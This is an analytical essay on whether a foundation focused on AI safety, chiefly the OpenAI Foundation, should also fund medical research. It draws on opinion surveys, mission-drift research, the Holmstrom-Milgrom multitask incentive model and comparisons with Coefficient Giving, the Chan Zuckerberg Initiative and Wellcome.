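| Pew, June 2025 | How do you feel about the growing use of AI in daily life? | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited |
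| Gallup, spring 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |

People seem more comfortable with AI helping to find drugs than with AI helping in their own treatment, so the foundation's kind of medical research is probably easier to defend in public than chatbots in clinics. The difference could partly reflect the surveys' dates and wording, since "at least a small role" is easy to agree with. All these surveys were done before the Hugging Face attack.

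The last row weakens the case for health grants. If four in five Americans, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, favour safety rules even when those rules slow progress, a funder does not need an Alzheimer's programme to get people to listen to its case for safety.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) come closer to testing whether talk of catastrophe puts people off. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, they showed headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Some read that AI might destroy humanity, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

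So a funder can talk about extinction without drawing attention away from everyday problems, but most people fear other things more. That favours funding some work beyond extinction risk, though not necessarily medicine. Research on how chatbots affect children would address a common worry more directly than a cancer vaccine would, and the foundation already plans to fund such research under resilience.

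None of these surveys or experiments measured trust in a funder, so it is a guess that a medical grant makes people more willing to believe the same foundation about AI risk. Researchers could easily test this by describing an imaginary AI foundation to several thousand people, telling some that it funds only AI safety and others that it also funds medicine, and asking how much they believe its warnings. The answer might help foundations promote themselves more than it helps the public. If health grants made people trust OpenAI's safety claims without making the claims any truer, voters might stop demanding protections they need.

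### Political attacks on AI donors

Donors who focus on preventing catastrophe have faced political attacks, and some of their defenders hope that visible good works would protect them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to shape regulation through "fear-mongering". In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) reported that the Trump White House had sharply criticised effective altruism, drawing attention to the movement's interest in animal welfare and in the value of future people. Effective altruism tries to find the causes in which each dollar does the most good. It has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, and some of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to it.

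Giving to health causes did not protect Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from political attack. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked him over a 2010 remark on GiveWell's blog, where Amodei had explained his own donations and said that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Anyone choosing between a charity that saves infants and one that saves adults has to make some such comparison, but it sounds terrible when quoted alone. A funder with a wide range of causes makes more of these comparisons, and opponents can quote any of them. An Alzheimer's programme carries less of this risk than a full comparison of lives, animals and future generations, because a foundation can defend it without saying whose death matters more.

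OpenAI's charitable giving has not kept it out of political trouble either. A committee of the House of Representatives is investigating Altman's business dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine them. Both actions concern conflicts of interest, which grants cannot resolve.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff give a deeper reason why safety funders can look remote. They describe philanthropy against extreme AI risk as an elite-led project that began among a small group of thinkers with wealthy technology donors. AI safety funders mostly presented their cause as a technical problem and drew little public interest, whereas campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented theirs early on as social problems and built mass movements.

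Medical grants would change this only slightly. Six research institutions are also an elite, and patients who benefit from their work will not join a movement for safer AI as a result. Funding churches, unions and parents' groups that want rules for AI would address the weakness more directly, but it would also invite the accusation of partisanship that the funder hoped to escape. Campos and Schiff report that the applied alternative also has critics, who accuse projects labelled "AI for good" of serving companies' interests and offering technical fixes for social problems.

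Safety grants can also damage a funder's credibility. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy. Campos and Schiff describe a continuing dispute over the grant. Some people in the field think it helped OpenAI speed up dangerous technology. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave a safety-minded funder some influence over OpenAI.

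A funder that supports only AI safety may have no clear success to show the public for decades, even if it has prevented a disaster. A drug trial, by contrast, gives a result within years. A good record in medicine would show that a foundation can choose competent people and admit failures, but it would be little evidence of good judgement on alignment, where the experts, methods and signs of success are all different.

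## What a broad scope does to a foundation's results

A foundation that funds both safety and health may do worse at safety as a result, even if it has enough money for both. Critics often call this mission drift, in which an organisation's activity gradually moves away from its founding purpose. Drift differs from a deliberate change because nobody decides on it. Suppose a safety funder pays to test medical chatbots for dangerous advice, then pays to improve the chatbots, then pays hospitals to install them. After five years, half its budget might go on medical software, though its board never voted for a health programme. A board that announces a health programme, explains it and gives it a budget may still be making a mistake, but outsiders can object at the time.

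Most research on mission drift concerns organisations that earn money while pursuing a social aim. In *Mission Drift What Leads and How to Avoid*, Petrini warns that such organisations may put their financial aims first. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* traces drift to heavy dependence on one provider of resources and to conflicting demands from outside. The OpenAI Foundation depends on OpenAI for nearly all its wealth, so by this account its main risk of drift comes from the company, and cancelling the Alzheimer's programme would not reduce that risk.

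Mowshowitz objects to a decision that the foundation made openly, so the Alzheimer's programme isn't itself a case of drift. The foundation promised money for curing diseases in October 2025, six months before it announced the first medical grants. It even disclosed a small change of emphasis in March, in a footnote where Taylor explained that "Health & Curing Diseases" had become "Life Sciences" to reflect a focus on biology and medical research.

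The foundation's priorities could still drift within the undivided $25 billion. Resilience might receive 40% of the spending in 2027 and 15% in 2031 without any director voting to reduce safety's share. Spending within Resilience could also shift from model safety towards cybersecurity and schools. Until the foundation publishes how it intends to divide the money, outsiders have no plan to compare its spending with.

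### Attention and expertise

A broad scope could weaken safety work, even with the same safety budget, by leaving the board less time for it. Suppose a board spends 40 hours a year discussing grants and divides the time equally among the four areas in Taylor's plan. Resilience would get ten hours, and if its four parts also shared equally, model safety would get two and a half. A sensible board would not divide its time so mechanically, and the OpenAI Foundation has a separate safety committee, but every new programme brings its own budgets, appointments and disputes.

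A broad funder may also choose a leader who knows one field much better than another. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls spending most of his time there on global health and wellbeing. He was glad colleagues worked on AI risk, but at first he doubted the work was as important or tractable as they believed. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, and he now thinks people who expected AGI soon made much better predictions than he did. A funder focused only on AI safety would have been less likely to choose a chief executive with those doubts. Still, his doubts did not stop Coefficient Giving's safety funding, which dates from 2015, because other people there ran that work.

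The OpenAI Foundation risks spreading its staff thinly. It advertised more than 20 positions while working on Alzheimer's, open data, biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, children, jobs and community groups. If it hired 24 people and divided them equally, each of the eight fields would have three, some of them administrators. Three people can run a small programme well, but in model safety they would struggle to judge everything from interpretability research to independent testing.

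Cancelling the health work would not solve the shortage of experienced safety grantmakers, because an Alzheimer's specialist can't simply take over alignment grants. A broad scope does more harm where programmes share scarce staff, such as lawyers, grant managers and a future executive director.

### The pull towards results that are easy to count

Funders cannot count the disasters that safety programmes prevent in the way they can count the patients that health programmes reach. Campos and Schiff add that some harms from AI lie in the future, so funders get little useful feedback on which strategies work. People responsible for both kinds of work may therefore come to favour health, where they can show success.

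Holmstrom and Milgrom developed the standard economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the model, an employer hires a worker for several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker decides how to divide effort among the tasks, and more effort on one makes further effort on the others harder. Their main illustration is teaching. Schools can test basic skills much more easily than they can measure curiosity or creative thinking. If teachers earn more when test scores rise, they will spend more time on what the test covers and less on everything else.

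When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best reward for measured performance is, in simplified notation:

α = (B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + R)

Here α is the reward. B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the first and second tasks is worth to the employer, and s is how much effort the worker takes from the second task for each unit added to the first. R is the cost of making pay uncertain, which is higher when the measurement is less reliable or the worker dislikes risk more.

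Suppose an extra hour on test material is worth 1, an extra hour on creative thinking is worth 2, and each hour added to test material takes 0.8 of an hour from creative thinking. The formula's numerator is then 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. In theory the school should penalise high scores, but teachers could easily lower the scores on purpose, so the school should pay a fixed salary. Better tests of basic skills would not change this, because the school still could not measure creative thinking.

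A fixed salary works only if people will do some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they will, up to a point, which seems reasonable for staff who chose to work at a foundation. Their model also covers a customer who can measure when a builder finishes but not how carefully the builder works. If the job is worthless without careful work, the customer should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk.

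An experiment in western Kenya supports the basic prediction. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools, half of which offered teachers prizes based on pupils' exam results. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes, and teachers held more preparation sessions. But teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, and the pupils' gains did not last. Foundations seldom pay such bonuses, but their directors respond to other rewards, such as press coverage, praise from the board or a larger budget next year.

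Suppose a director has ten units of effort to divide between health and safety. The board can count the patients reached but not the accidents prevented. The first unit spent on health does 10 points of good, the second does 9, and so on down to 1. The first unit spent on safety does 20 points, the second 18, and so on down to 2. A director who cares only about the total puts 3 units into health and 7 into safety, which does 125 points of good.

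Now suppose the board rewards the director for every unit of effort on health, and the director weighs the reward together with the good done. The table's first column gives the reward in the same points.

| Reward per unit of health effort | Effort on health | Effort on safety | Good from health | Good from safety | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 27 | 98 | 125 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
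| 12 | 7 | 3 | 49 | 54 | 103 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

The largest reward doubles the health results that the board can see but cuts the total good by more than half, even though the director has not been lazy or dishonest. A moderate reward does less damage, because the first few units of safety work are valuable enough for the director to do them anyway.

One remedy is to forbid the competing task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should restrict a worker's outside activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure. The employer should forbid the activity that most easily draws too much attention, even if it is more valuable than one the employer allows. Critics of health grants therefore have a better argument than the claim that medicine is unimportant. A safety foundation might be right to refuse a good medical programme because its staff would find the work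 so rewarding that they would neglect safety.

The other remedy is to give the tasks to different people. In the model, the employer does best to assign each task to one person and to group the hardest tasks to measure in one job and the easiest in another. Suppose the board hires a health director with a budget for 3 units of work and a safety director with a budget for 7. The board can then reward the health director strongly for reaching patients, because that director has no safety work to neglect. If the reward leads the health director to work harder and add a fourth unit, total good rises to 132. The board pays the safety director a fixed salary and asks outside experts to review the safety work.

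Separate teams also need separate budgets. If the board moved 4 units from the safety team to the health team after a year in which health had more visible results, total good from the original ten units would fall to 103, as it did with one director and a reward of 12. The board, too, has several tasks and an audience that sees only some of the results. It could protect the safety team by setting that team's budget for several years and agreeing not to cut it merely because the health team reports larger numbers.

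A foundation that funded only safety would still have the problem. Safety funders can count papers, trainees and completed tests, and may neglect work that produces none of these. An organisation that trains 100 researchers a year may look more successful than one that persuades a company to delay a dangerous model, especially if the company keeps the delay secret.

### What breadth can add

The two kinds of work can share scientific staff where their subjects overlap. A biologist who can judge a vaccine project can often judge a pathogen detection project, which serves both aims. Alzheimer's biology and alignment research overlap much less. The OpenAI Foundation's two programmes have at least some contact, since Zaremba thanks Trefethen in the acknowledgements of his essay on resilience.

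A broad funder can also notice work that falls between two fields. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on global health in a world with very advanced AI and expected to spend $10–30 million. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the programme covers both risks and benefits, especially for people in low- and middle-income countries, and is not mainly about building new medical AI tools. A funder that works only on safety might not know enough about health systems to choose such grants, while a health funder might not follow AI closely enough. But even $30 million would be at most 3% of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, so most of its work does not need knowledge of both fields.

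Teams within a foundation can also learn useful methods from each other. Coefficient Giving changed how it approved grants so that its technical safety team could move faster, and it reports that other teams are considering something similar. A health team could teach a safety team how to run a large prize or monitor a long project. Separate foundations can copy each other too, though they may learn about a useful change later.

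Funding a wide range of causes probably helps a foundation recruit for health more than for safety. A disease programme attracts scientists who would never apply to an AI safety fund, but they would not do the safety work. Berger writes that some people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, which they regard as comparably useful. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy left in 2025, which is a reason to doubt that a wide range of causes helps a funder keep its AI experts. Berger was sorry to lose them but pleased that specialised research organisations such as METR and Forethought were now good places to do such work.

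The best argument for breadth, and one of the practical reasons for worldview diversification, is that a funder that loses faith in one cause can move its money quickly if it already has staff in another. If a safety-only foundation lost faith in safety work, its staff would have to recommend closing their own programmes. Breadth can also help safety in this way. Coefficient Giving had spent a decade building a safety team, so it could increase its safety spending quickly when AI advanced faster than Berger expected.

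This protection against error is worth little if the foundation never moves money between its teams. Each team has its own grantees and supporters, so a foundation with two established programmes may keep both at their old size long after the evidence has changed. Fixed budgets make this worse, although they keep safety from losing money to programmes whose results are easier to count. Fixing budgets for three or four years and then reviewing them openly would be a reasonable compromise for most causes, but for AI the review may need to come sooner.

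### Four foundations compared

Coefficient Giving, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Wellcome and the OpenAI Foundation have made different choices about scope. Their funding figures show each foundation's priorities but can't be compared exactly, because they cover different periods and mix money promised with money spent.

| Foundation | Scope | Spending by area |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Many causes, with separate teams | In 2025, $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training; more than $400 million for global health and farm animals |
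| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Education, social causes and science from 2015; mainly AI and biology since 2025 | About $4 billion for basic science from 2016 to 2025; $450 million for justice and immigration work in 2021 |
| Wellcome | Health research since 1936 | £16 billion planned over ten years from 2022, almost all for health |
| OpenAI Foundation | Health, resilience, jobs and communities since 2025 | In 2026, at least $225 million for health, more than $130 million for resilience, and $250 million for jobs |

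Coefficient Giving is the best evidence that a broad funder can take safety seriously. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving says it is scaling up because transformative AI may arrive soon and the world is not ready. Its total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, so the 2024 total was probably about $650 million. This work's share of its giving therefore rose from about a quarter to about a third in a year, while Coefficient Giving continued to fund health on a large scale.

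These commitments also show that safety funding can grow faster than many people expected, though it will take years to find out whether the extra money is well spent. A funder devoted entirely to AI might have expanded sooner, since Berger says the technical safety team had a slow start.

Coefficient Giving funds many causes but makes individuals responsible for particular problems, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise. Lewis Bollard has led its farm animal work since 2015, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs its biosecurity work, so neither has to weigh one cause against the other. Berger and other senior staff still have to divide money among the teams, and he writes that they try to make the last dollar do about as much good in each one. To do that, they have to compare a life saved with a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe, so they still face the measurement problem.

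The organisation's reported results show how hard that comparison is. Berger credits the organisation's grants for proven health programmes with saving more than 100,000 lives. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that a diagnostics company the organisation supported has distributed 3 million sickle cell tests across 40 countries. For safety, Berger's main example is MATS, a training programme that received $250,000 in 2019 and began with five fellows. It now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and by its own account more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a real success in building a field, but these figures measure people trained, not harm prevented. All these results come from the funder or its grantees.

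Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan started the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in December 2015 and promised it 99% of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes. It worked on education, housing, immigration, criminal justice and disease. In 2021 it handed much of its justice and immigration work to two outside organisations, along with $450 million, and in 2023 it cut jobs in education. In November 2025 the couple made Biohub, their network of biology institutes, the main focus of their giving. They planned to combine AI with large-scale biology and to double their spending on basic science over the next decade. Zuckerberg said they made the change because the science had been the most impactful part of their work.

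He may be right. The initiative's CELLxGENE database gives researchers free access to measurements of more than 100 million individual cells, while students and parents in Brooklyn and Kansas protested against the online learning programme it supported. But the change also fits the tendency to favour countable results. A funder can count a database's cells and users, but it can't measure exactly how much it changed a country's prisons. Politics may also have mattered, since the initiative ended its support for immigration advocacy in 2025, when such work had become riskier for a technology billionaire. The couple narrowed their giving towards applied AI and biology, not towards AI safety.

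Wellcome, a British foundation created by the will of the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome in 1936, has stayed within one field, health, for almost 90 years. In 2020 it announced that it would support basic discovery research and concentrate on mental health, infectious disease and the effects of climate change on health. Climate was an openly announced addition, but it was still connected to the foundation's original purpose. Wellcome's long experience in health has produced results that outsiders can check. The Sanger Institute, which it funded, sequenced about a third of the first human genome. In a trial published in 2005, researchers it supported in Asia found that 15% of patients given artesunate for severe malaria died, compared with 22% of those given the older drug, quinine.

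Wellcome shows what a foundation can achieve by working patiently in one field, but its record only partly supports specialisation. That field includes genetics, malaria, psychiatry and climate, so it may be as varied as the OpenAI Foundation's whole programme. Wellcome also works in medicine, where success is much easier to show than in preventing AI disasters.

It is too early to judge the OpenAI Foundation's results. Its separate heads for life sciences and resilience are consistent with the model's conclusion about dividing jobs, but the two programmes still share one undivided commitment. Zaremba's programme also combines model safety with work that is easier to count, such as detecting outbreaks and protecting institutions from hackers. The foundation could reduce the incentive to favour that work by giving model safety its own head and a published budget.

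### Studies of scope and performance

No study appears to measure how the breadth of a foundation's work affects what its grants achieve. Such a study would need a common measure of success for foundations with very different aims, and few foundations publish enough about their failures to provide one.

Most research on nonprofits and drift examines the effects of adopting business methods, not of having a broad scope. Suykens, De Rynck and Verschuere (2019), in *Nonprofit organizations in between the nonprofit and market spheres*, reviewed 49 articles on changes in nonprofits' missions, income, governance and management, and found numerous harmful effects. Maier and Meyer, in *Nonprofit Organizations Becoming Business-Like*, began a larger review with 2,401 articles. They excluded articles that favoured business methods without offering evidence but accepted articles with a critical stance,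 so their collection may lean towards the critics. Hersberger-Langloh, Stühlinger and Schnurbein (2021), in *Institutional isomorphism and nonprofit managerialism*, note that some researchers think business methods lead to mission drift while others find that they improve performance. None of this settles whether a foundation should fund two causes or one, since a charity can adopt or avoid business methods whatever its scope.

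Researchers can test for drift more directly in microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people, because a lender's average loan should grow if it starts to prefer richer customers. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) examined 379 lenders in 74 countries and found no general increase in loan size over time, although lenders that earned more per customer tended to make larger loans. Drift was therefore a risk but not inevitable, at least among lenders whose records were good enough for rating agencies to examine. Foundations have no equally simple measure of how far they have moved from preventing AI disasters.

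Economists have studied breadth more thoroughly in companies than in foundations. Philip Berger and Eli Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, compared American companies that worked in several industries with specialised companies in the same industries. Between 1986 and 1991, the broad companies were worth 13–15% less than their parts would have been separately. However, Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, found that companies that chose to diversify already differed from those that did not. Once they adjusted for these differences, the gap shrank and sometimes became an advantage.

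The same difficulty would affect any simple comparison of foundations. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative narrowed its work after its founders had decided which part was succeeding. If its science does well over the next ten years, that may be partly because they kept a programme that was already strong, and dropping the weaker ones may not have helped.
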